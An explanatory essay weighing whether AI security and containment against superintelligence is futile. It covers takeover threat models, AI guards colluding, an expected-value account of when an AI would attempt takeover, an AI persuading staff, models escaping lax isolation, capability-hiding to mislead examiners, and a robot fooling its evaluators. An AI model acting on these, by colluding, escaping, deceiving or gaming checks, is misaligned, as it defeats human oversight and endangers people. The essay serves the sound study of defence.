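The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options, and asks why so many people assume that controlling a superintelligence's options is hopeless. The best reason he finds is what he calls the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis. It holds that only another superintelligent agent, or a group of them, can keep a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage, which is a position strong enough to take over the world.

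The argument is that humans might not be able to secure a highly capable AI system on their own. Humans could not have thought of some plans, so nobody can block them ahead of time. Defenders could still watch what the AI does and stop it partway, unless humans also fail to recognise the plan until it is too late.

If the hypothesis is true, people need superintelligent guards, and the guards create a new danger. If ten such agents keep an eleventh in check, all eleven could take over by acting together. Preventing this collusion may be very hard. *AI safety mindset* argues that superintelligences could probably cooperate even where ordinary game theory predicts that each will betray the other, and it criticizes people who propose setting AIs against each other for imagining that the AIs would give up on cooperating. Carlsmith adds that disaster doesn't require collusion, because things would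 look bleak even if all the agents escaped human control separately.

Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true, and he does not treat collusion as certain. He is pessimistic about humans restraining a full superintelligence with help only from fairly weak AIs. But he thinks people conclude too quickly that, because some control over the AI's motivations will be necessary, they should work on nothing else. An AI that can easily take over in many ways needs extremely reliable motives to be safe, while one with only a few risky ways to do so may decide that the attempt isn't worthwhile.

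A defence doesn't have to be unbeatable to be useful against an attacker that weighs its risks. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. If it maximises expected value, it will attempt a takeover only when it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. A defence that lowers that chance from 70% to 50% would therefore prevent the attempt, even though the AI would still have succeeded half the time. Offering the AI more for cooperating would also help, because it would raise the threshold. But lowering the chance from 99.9% to 99% would change nothing, and an AI that placed no value on cooperating would try however small its chance.

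### What the containment theorem proves

Some people have gone further and claimed to settle the matter mathematically. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can perfectly contain a superintelligence, whoever or whatever carries it out. The argument would apply to Carlsmith's superintelligent guards as well as to human ones.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this correctly in finite time for every program and input.

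Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Given any program R and input D, the checker always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people. The proof turns this checker into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and input I for which one wants to know whether T halts.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world, and then carries out some action that definitely harms people.
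3. Running T harms nobody because it is isolated. The new program therefore causes harm if T halts, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. If the checker finds that it is harmful, T halts. If the checker finds that it is harmless, T runs forever.

The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions is harmful. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Deciding when to stop it requires a perfect checker, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

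The proof is correct, and its underlying idea is much older than the paper, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The proof implies much less about security than the headline on the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* suggests.

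The definition requires the strategy to stop everything harmful and permit everything harmless, but a defender can give up the second requirement. A checker could approve a program only if it can prove within an hour that the program is harmless. It would refuse many harmless programs, including some it would have approved after another hour, but as long as its proofs are sound it would never approve a harmful one. The theorem does not rule out such a checker. The paper infers that defenders must accept some positive rate of error, which is true, but they can choose to err only by refusing harmless programs.

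Alfonseca and colleagues object that such methods work only for very restricted programs, and that no restricted program could handle the problems people want superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a serious practical worry about how useful a safely confined AI would be, but it does not prove that confinement fails.

CSER instead replies that the theorem concerns a method that works for every possible program, whereas a defender has to deal with one system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design the AI so that it is easier to check and never runs arbitrary programs. The paper's own example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting, supports this reply. The paper notes that nobody then knew for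 certain which program with five internal states was the champion. No general method can identify these champions, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

CSER does not claim that this makes a real AI predictable. A system can be too complicated for anyone to understand even if no theorem rules out understanding it, and today's large models are far more complicated than five-state programs.

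The theorem can't supply a level of capability above which security becomes futile, because it holds at every level. An ordinary programming language can also express any program, so the same proof shows that nobody can build a perfect harm checker for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety and are, for practical purposes, fairly confident in them. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reason would be that the AI is intelligent and possibly hostile, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue.

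### What follows for work below that level

Even if there is a level of capability above which no defence changes the outcome, it does not safely follow that security work should stop.

It is unclear where this level lies. The security engineer on LessWrong thought that an AI no better than humans at finding flaws, but significantly faster, would probably be enough. *AI safety mindset* describes a gap like that between a human and a mouse. *The Problem*, an essay warning of the dangers of superintelligence, reports that Anthropic associated one of its risk levels with AI that could clearly avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. An AI that could do that once loose might still be unable to escape a well-guarded laboratory. Each defence may fail at a different level of capability, in which case the failure of one would be only weak evidence about the others.

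A successful attack also doesn't show that AI has passed the relevant level. OpenAI's models got around their isolation in July 2026, but one expert called that isolation "extremely lax". If the security engineer is right that skilled human testers almost always get in, most organisations have lived for decades with defences that a determined attacker could beat. They still benefit from those defences because breaking in takes attackers time and effort. To show that security is futile against an AI, one would have to show that the time and effort no longer matter to it, which is a stronger claim than that it could eventually get in.

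Defenders might not know when AI has reached that level. Alfonseca and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that people may not even be able to tell when superintelligent machines have arrived. Like their main result, this rules out a test that works for all programs, but not a good test of a particular one. The practical difficulty is that a misaligned AI may mislead its examiners by hiding its capabilities or exaggerating them. If its makers had a policy of abandoning security above a certain level, a weaker AI would gain by pretending to be stronger, because they would then stop guarding it. Defenders who stop too soon may lose to an AI they could have contained, which is worse than wasting some money by continuing too long.

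Security work done before an AI becomes unbeatable need not be wasted. In an article for the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that Bostrom wants control methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. On that view, the prospect of an unbeatable AI makes security more urgent before such an AI exists, when a thief might steal an unfinished model or a prototype might escape before anyone had discovered what was wrong with it.

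The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for better solutions but does not solve the problem. A laboratory that keeps its model secure for an extra year and spends that year on alignment may have changed the outcome. If it spends the year training a more powerful model that nobody knows how to align, it has probably only delayed the same outcome.

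## The case that some defences hold against any intelligence

Some attacks are impossible, however intelligent the attacker is. This is an objection to the case for futility, which relies on attacks that defenders can't think of. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, summarises their 2025 report on this idea for RAND, a US research organisation. They hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, because it would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

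They think safeguards that rest on such limits might stop some attacks, delay others and make the rest easier to detect, though they do not expect perfect containment. To identify these safeguards, they borrow four components from security engineering. Primitives are the basic building blocks, such as a mathematical operation that is hard to reverse. Protocols combine primitives into a procedure, and practices keep the procedure usable by people. The threat model is a description of what the attacker can do.

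Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with a story in which Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Alice encrypts the message, scrambling it with a secret key that Bob also has. Each time AIvan gains a new ability, Alice and Bob add a defence. At first AIvan can find keys stored on their computers, so they move the keys offline. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, which blocks the radio signals that electronics give off. Next they adopt post-quantum algorithms, encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and they fall back on a one-time pad, an old method that uses a long random key only once.

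These defences offer guarantees of very different strength. Some rest on information theory, some on the difficulty of a calculation, some on a proof about software, and some on the laws of physics.

### Secrecy that rests on missing information

The one-time pad is the clearest example of a defence that an attacker cannot beat by thinking harder. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word STAY. They already share four random numbers, 7, 2, 21 and 11, which nobody else has seen. Alice numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the shared numbers to her letters in order, starting again from A whenever she passes Z. S is 18, so adding 7 gives 25, which is Z. The whole message becomes ZVVJ, and Bob subtracts the same numbers to recover it.

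AIvan intercepts ZVVJ and tries every possible key. One of them gives STAY, but others give quite different messages.

| Key | What ZVVJ becomes |
|---|---|
| 7, 2, 21, 11 | STAY |
| 20, 10, 17, 5 | FLEE |
| 18, 13, 18, 5 | HIDE |

There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible keys, and for any four-letter message m, exactly one of them turns m into ZVVJ. Alice chose her key at random, so

P(ZVVJ | m) = 1/456,976 for every m.

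ZVVJ was equally likely whatever Alice wrote, so seeing it gives AIvan no reason to favour one message over another. If AIvan was 70% sure beforehand that she would write STAY, it should still be 70% sure. It has learned only that her message has four letters. A faster computer would not help, because the intercepted letters contain no other information about what she wrote.

The proof requires the key to be random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never used again. Suppose Alice reuses the key to send HELP, which becomes OGGA. AIvan can subtract OGGA from ZVVJ, letter by letter, which cancels out the key and leaves the difference between STAY and HELP. If AIvan then guesses either word correctly, it can work out the other.

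During the Second World War, a Soviet manufacturer printed duplicates of some one-time pads, and American codebreakers spent years using the duplicates to read parts of secret messages. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a LessWrong post about running an AI inside perfectly secret encryption, cites the pad's wartime failures as a reason to keep looking for flaws in a plan that comes with a proof.

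Even AIvan's new physics would not change the arithmetic, but it might expose the key. Alice usually gets her random numbers from physical noise, and if AIvan learned to predict that noise, it could reconstruct the pad.

The same mathematics offers some protection against persuasion. If one employee holds ZVVJ and another holds the key, AIvan could win over either one and still not learn the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend shared secrets of this kind, along with rules that require several people to approve an action. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. If AIvan had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people, it would persuade all three only about once in a thousand attempts. But the chances may well not be independent, because an argument that works on one employee could work on colleagues with the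 same training and worries.

### Secrecy that rests on hard calculations

To send a terabyte of data with a one-time pad, Alice must first get a terabyte of key to Bob in secret. This is inconvenient, so almost everyone uses encryption with short keys instead. An attacker who intercepts enough of that traffic usually has enough information to recover the message, and only the amount of computation required prevents it.

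RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on large prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. A small product like 3,233 is easy to split into 53 × 61, but if the product is hundreds of digits long, the best publicly known methods would take an ordinary computer far too long.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that an attacker who has to guess a random password can't guess faster than the available computers allow. At a billion billion guesses per second, finding a random 128-bit key would take about 5 trillion years on average. This estimate assumes that attackers have to guess, which nobody has proved. Lohn points out that most encryption in use today isn't provably secure, and that experts only believe it is hard to break. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could break it.

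Expert belief of this kind has a mixed record. The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in it. Anthropic reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to cut the expected number of operations needed to attack the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, had already proved weak enough for a laptop to break in an hour.

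AES, the most widely used cipher for encryption with a shared key, has held up much better. At first the model made little attempt to improve on existing attacks, because it assessed the task as impossible. After further prompting it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but only against a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attack would also require the victim to encrypt an impossibly large number of messages chosen by the attacker.

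### What the findings of December 2026 changed

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 is a good test of these guarantees, because it concerns weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on now. The companies say the weaknesses, which lie in the mathematics itself, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute.

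Few people know how severe the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor the US government has named the affected algorithms. They also haven't said whether the findings break those algorithms or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

Either way, the findings concern computational hardness. They don't affect the one-time pad, because the ciphertext ZVVJ could still be any four-letter word. They also don't refute any proof that a program follows its specification, although a program that correctly implements a broken encryption method still produces messages that an attacker can read. Unplugging a cable also still stops an AI from sending data through it, even if the AI can break every cipher on the internet.

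The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, so these particular weaknesses do not carry over to them. But their security, like that of the old cryptography, rests on an unproved assumption, and less than a week before the joint statement Anthropic had published separate results that made this assumption look slightly weaker.

Those results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with a repeating algebraic structure that makes the standards more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that Anthropic found a way for a quantum computer to exploit this structure. The advantage appears only when each repeating block is extremely large, whereas the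 standards keep the blocks at a fixed, modest size and gain strength by adding more.

The new method is far worse than previously known attacks at breaking the current standards. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) therefore advises organisations that already use these standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change than through the attack.

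This is consistent with the official calls for speed, because those mostly concern systems that still use older cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency also wants organisations to be able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. The article quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

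CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends keeping replacements ready and combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker must defeat all of them. A single mathematical discovery could still undermine several of them. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a general conjecture about how hard certain problems are, and that this has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices.

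An AI's failure to break a method can also give people more reason to trust it. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without the special structure, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. This is useful to anyone choosing a cipher for the next ten years, but it is much weaker evidence of security against a superintelligence, which might succeed where today's models fail.

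### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Ordinary testing tries a limited number of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof, which took about 20 person-years, that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires. The proof rules out whole categories of error that attackers routinely exploit, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Later proofs covered the translation into machine code on some processors and the kernel's ability to keep programs apart.

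This isolation has also worked in practice. DARPA, a US defence research agency, had professional attackers test an unmanned helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4. The attackers started with full control of one part of the system and could not get into the rest.

But the proof describes a model of the machine, and real machines do things that the model leaves out. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let programs learn the contents of off-limits memory. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as described, so the disclosure did not make them wrong, but seL4's developers still had to add protection against Meltdown on affected chips.

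Lohn sensibly concludes from this kind of case that even a superintelligent AI couldn't directly break software with a correct proof of security, so defenders can concentrate on the smaller job of protecting the proof's assumptions, such as reliable hardware. This job is more manageable because a kernel's assumptions fit on a page or two, while nobody could list all the possible bugs in an ordinary operating system. But the approach depends on somebody having written down the right assumptions, and a superintelligence would be good at finding the missing ones.

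Some people want to build nearly everything this way. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI should write software, design hardware, and prove that both meet safety requirements chosen by humans. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things humans can.

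Their plan relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The AI may need enormous ingenuity to find a proof, but a short program that people understand completely can check it line by line. People then don't need to trust the AI, because a sound checker rejects a false proof however clever its author is. This partly answers the worry about relying on AI to defend against AI, though an untrustworthy AI could still refuse to help or prove something subtly different from what people wanted.

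Finding proofs has become much easier since 2023. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the serious obstacles lie in applying proofs to the physical world. A proof gives certainty about symbols. To draw a conclusion about the physical world, people also need an accurate model of the relevant part of it and accurate data about its current state. They have neither for many of the threats that worry people most. For instance, proving that a new virus could not harm anyone would require a precise model of the human body. People would also have to keep inspecting physical equipment, because a proof about a machine's design does not guarantee that the machine still matches the design. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles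 soon.

Dickson's criticism seems right for guarantees such as "this AI will never harm people", because nobody can write that down as a property of a program. It has much less force against narrower claims, such as that one program cannot write to another's memory. A laboratory that wants to confine an AI could use many proofs of these narrower claims, but most laboratories' systems have very few.

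### Limits set by physics

A physical limit can protect a system even if its software is full of flaws. As Lohn notes, attackers cannot extract information faster than the connection carries it. Copying one terabyte of model weights would take about 12 days at a megabyte per second and about 32 years at a kilobyte per second. An AI might compress the weights somewhat or find another way to get them out, but it could not make the connection carry data any faster.

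How much a slow connection helps depends on what the defenders are trying to prevent. It is an excellent defence against the theft of a huge amount of data, but it does very little to stop a message to an employee, which might need only a few hundred bytes.

Physics also limits prediction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even an AI with unlimited intelligence and computing power could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, because small uncertainties about their present state grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they become worse than a guess from historical averages.

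In a chaotic system, better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If the error doubles every hour, measuring a thousand times more precisely gains about ten hours, and a million times more precisely about twenty. Perfect precision is impossible because quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that uncertainty eventually affects things people can see.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that they amplify tiny uncertainties, but it is still an open question whether the brain as a whole does. Heninger and Johnson consider it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, and they suggest that this might make people harder to manipulate.

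They acknowledge that a superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it could not predict the details. It could also respond to events as they happened. A ship's captain does not know next month's weather but can still cross the ocean by changing course along the way. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that must fix its whole plan in advance, perhaps because it expects to lose contact with the outside, but much less of an obstacle to one that can keep talking to people and adjust what it tells them.

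Lohn thinks a highly intelligent AI is less likely to break limits like these, as some people imagine it would, than to find some unexpected way to make the assumptions behind them false. Human attackers have got past defences that looked absolute in roughly the same way.

### Objections to the RAND report

The RAND report suggests that many existing safeguards against people might be enough to keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. One critic, who thinks that AI could cause human extinction, calls this clearly incorrect and considers many of the safeguards unconvincing because people have already defeated them. Air-gapping, or disconnecting a computer from every outside network, did not stop Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Someone who can manipulate the staff can get past a Faraday cage or obtain an encryption key. Limits on bandwidth may not matter if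 the AI needs to send very little.

None of these failures broke a law of physics or mathematics. Stuxnet could cross an air gap on a USB stick, and an employee who is manipulated into handing over a key does not weaken the cipher. The examples are therefore consistent with the claim that some limits hold against any intelligence. But they also show that a system can be unsafe even when one of its components rests on such a limit. Because defenders need the whole system to be safe, the critic has the stronger argument about existing safeguards.

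Another objection is that the thorough, repeated security evaluations the report calls for could take years. The critic thinks this would be far too slow if takeoff were even moderately fast, and that defenders would need to plan much further ahead. When a better model comes out, defenders may have to revise their confidence in a cipher, but they will not need to revise the proof behind the one-time pad.

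The critic worries most about how much would need protecting. The report is about stopping an AI when it tries to do harm, by protecting critical infrastructure, rather than confining the AI in a laboratory. An AI might, for example, try to kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into submission. To prevent this, defenders would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, networked conventional weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants, and self-driving cars that an attacker could use as weapons. The critic doubts that anyone could find enough careful people to guard all of this. An AI might also invent a weapon that nobody has thought of, or divert a large object in space towards the Earth, and cryptography would not help against either.

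Even if such a programme were feasible, someone would have to fund it. Many political leaders don't yet accept that AI threatens human survival, and the critic notes that RAND's own experts still doubt that anything needs to be done.

The critic still doesn't want people to abandon the approach. If it worked, it would protect against any dangerous AI, including one that anyone could download or one that obeyed a terrorist, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Aligning or confining one laboratory's AI can't do that. The critic agrees with the report that several people in sequence are harder to persuade than one, but isn't sure that this would make an AI's chance of success vanishingly small, as the report concludes. The critic would be reassured if governments gave fewer people access to dangerous weapons and infrastructure, made it necessary for an attacker to persuade more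 people, and tracked how good AI models are becoming at manipulation and other dangerous skills.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater could accept much of this, because they describe their aim as making things harder for the AI and gaining time to respond. But if the main benefit is time, the report's case depends on what a superintelligence can do in that time, which the laws of physics don't settle.

### Playing chess without a queen

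A popular analogy compares security to chess. Chess engines are far better than any human, yet a decent player can beat one that starts without its queen. On LessWrong, Azulay suggests that safeguards might give humans a similar advantage. If that advantage were large enough, a superintelligence could be much cleverer than its guards and still lose.

A rough calculation seems to support this. The best chess engines are rated about 3,500 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500. If a missing pawn lowers a player's rating by 200 points, and a queen is worth about ten pawns, an engine without its queen should play like someone rated 1,500. The grandmaster would be 1,000 points ahead and should score more than 99% against it.

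Games since 2024 have made the analogy less comforting. The volunteers who develop the engine Leela Chess Zero trained versions of it to play humans after starting with pieces missing. In fast games, Leela has beaten strong players, including some grandmasters, without a queen, and it usually beats grandmasters when it is missing only a knight. Humans do considerably better with more time to think.

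An ordinary engine plays badly without its queen because it assumes its opponent will find the best replies, and every move loses against those. Leela's special versions learned to exploit human mistakes by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated until the human makes one. The disadvantage of a missing queen depends on how well the engine can exploit its opponent's weaknesses, but the rating calculation treated it as fixed.

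The general point still holds, because no engine can checkmate anyone with a lone king, and so no player can win with a large enough handicap. But the games cast doubt on people's ability to judge how large is large enough, especially from experience with an opponent that was not trying to exploit them. Humans also did better in slow games, so a safeguard that gives defenders time to think may be more useful than its other effects suggest.

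Azulay calls the chess analogy imperfect, and one difference strongly favours the AI. Chess players know all the rules and can see the whole board, while defenders have to discover the rules as they go. Processors with the flaws disclosed in 2018, for example, had been in use for years before anyone knew that such attacks were possible.

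## The case that the effort is better spent elsewhere

Security work can have real benefits and still be a mistake if the same money and time would do more good elsewhere. The expected-value rule compares the work's gain with its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of that money and time. porby's hub failed partly because the people qualified to run it had research to do. People can therefore prefer to put the effort elsewhere without believing that a capable AI is unbeatable.

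### Where the next $100 million helps most

Suppose a foundation can give $100 million to either security or alignment research. People tend to do the most useful work first, so assume each further $100 million in a field helps half as much as the last. The invented figures in the table show how much the next grant would raise the chance of survival.

| Already spent in that field | Next $100 million on security | Next $100 million on alignment |
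|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| $100 million | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| $200 million | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| $300 million | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |

The first security grant would save 64 million of the people now alive, in expectation, but the same money would do two and a half times as much good in alignment. The first two grants should therefore go to alignment. The third should go to security, where it would gain 0.8 points, compared with only 0.5 in alignment. If the foundation keeps choosing the better option, its first six grants will put $400 million into alignment and $200 million into security, for a total gain of 4.95 points. Giving all six to alignment would gain about 3.9.

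The right choice therefore depends on what others have already paid for. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) argue in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that AI companies already have strong reasons to fund alignment work that makes their products more useful, so a government or charity that funds it adds little and may just replace the companies' money. The same goes for security. A company will usually pay to keep out ordinary criminals, so a donor probably adds more by funding protection that the company wouldn't buy.

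The table treats the two gains as separate, but they may multiply. Suppose again that survival requires both a working alignment method and a model that nobody steals, with chances of 20% and 50%. The overall chance is 10%. Raising the alignment chance by five percentage points brings it to 12.5%, while raising the security chance by five brings it only to 11%. If alignment were already 80% likely to work, the same five-point increase would add 2.5 points to the overall chance if made in alignment and 4 if made in security. Progress on alignment would therefore make security work more valuable. Because strong security takes years to build, some of that work may have to start before it looks like the best use of money.

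### Alignment research or a halt

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would rather make the AI safe than guard it, but alignment researchers may not finish in time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on technical governance at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that governments stop the race to build one.

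Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. Inspectors would track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow.

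The coalition would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would then take about 10^24 in two years, and the limit on training would no longer stop it.

They judged that defensive technology would not be enough on its own, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to launch than to stop, and defences against the rest may come too late. This is a good argument that defence can't replace a halt, but it doesn't show that the next $100 million would do more good if spent on campaigning for a halt than on defence.

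That depends on whether governments would agree. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will did not exist. Since then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic also urged the federal government to arrange training pauses.

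Suppose a successful halt would raise the chance of survival by 40 percentage points. A $100 million campaign with a 1 in 100 chance of achieving it would add 0.4 points in expectation, as much as the second security grant in the table. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would add 0.04 points, less than the fourth grant. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability. There is also little reason to expect returns on campaign spending to fall steadily, since most of the benefit would arrive only when governments signed an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and building up, which could deliver some of the benefit sooner.

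A halt would itself require security work. The plan for a halt calls for tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Companies would also keep the models they had already trained, and someone could still steal them.

### Safeguards that make a release worse

Some critics argue that protection can even do harm. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. They are writing about alignment, but the same could happen with any safeguard.

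Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing a model and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. It will release the model if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain $50 billion from the release but lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 0.5%. At a risk of 20%, the developer keeps the model to itself and no one is harmed. If engineers then add a safeguard that cuts the risk to 5%, the developer releases the model, and society takes on an expected loss of $500 billion for a gain of $50 billion. If the safeguard had cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss would have been $10 billion and the release would have been worthwhile.

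A separate problem is false assurance, where a safeguard makes people think a system is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues retell the case of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. People may also expect too much of safeguards later because those safeguards work on current models. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have done the world a favour by releasing its Bing chatbot with obvious faults, which alerted people to the problem without causing much harm.

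The evidence from other fields is suggestive. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. That finding doesn't show that the players were worse off overall, and unlike AI developers, hockey players bear much of the risk themselves.

There is good evidence in AI for the first half of the argument, that safeguards lead to releases. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, its model with exceptional hacking skills, and later released a successor to the public with safeguards. In November 2026 it delayed another model by six weeks to develop more protections, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if they were not good enough by January. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a wider shift toward companies saying that the safety of their models depends on these protections. None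 of this shows that the remaining risk was high enough to make a release harmful.

Guest and colleagues still want far more alignment work. They propose to deal with the valley by letting regulators block releases and by securing model weights so that reckless people can't steal and release an unsafe system. The valley argument is strongest against safeguards meant to make a release acceptable, and much weaker against protecting a model that its developer is not releasing.

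### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, offer a more radical argument. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because a fall now will break a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

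1. A safety failure will happen eventually.
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle whose conclusion is implausible but hard to escape. They doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and needs great precision, while almost any use of great power can cause damage. Preparing to limit the damage runs into the same difficulties.

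Another response is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, but they define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and people can learn from much smaller ones. OpenAI, for instance, tightened its security after the break-in at Hugging Face. Defenders can learn from small escapes like that one, or from attacking their own systems, without letting a disaster happen.

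The third premise also fails for some kinds of security. Cappelen and colleagues agree that locking a front door doesn't create more powerful burglars. Locking up model weights doesn't directly make the model more powerful either, though it might do so indirectly by encouraging the owner to invest more.

### Slower research and a bigger prize

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of protection for model weights in a 2024 report for RAND. A company at level 3 can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 might stop most operations that a leading state treats as a top priority.

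The higher levels would probably slow research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), a related RAND report on protecting discoveries about how to build AI, says that keeping out the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would hamper a company's safety researchers as well as everyone else. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that level 5 would slow a company so much that none will adopt it alone, though it relies on impressions from conversations with security specialists. Nobody seems to have measured the delay well.

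A delay at one careful company could let a careless one take the lead. If every company accepted the same restrictions, they would all slow down together, and people who want a halt would hardly see that as a drawback.

Jordan argues in *Hot Take* that good security could also make companies and countries race harder. Few people would pay to train a model that anyone could steal, because nobody would profit much from it. But if theft were impossible, whoever first built human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so the prize would be enormous. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to that situation.

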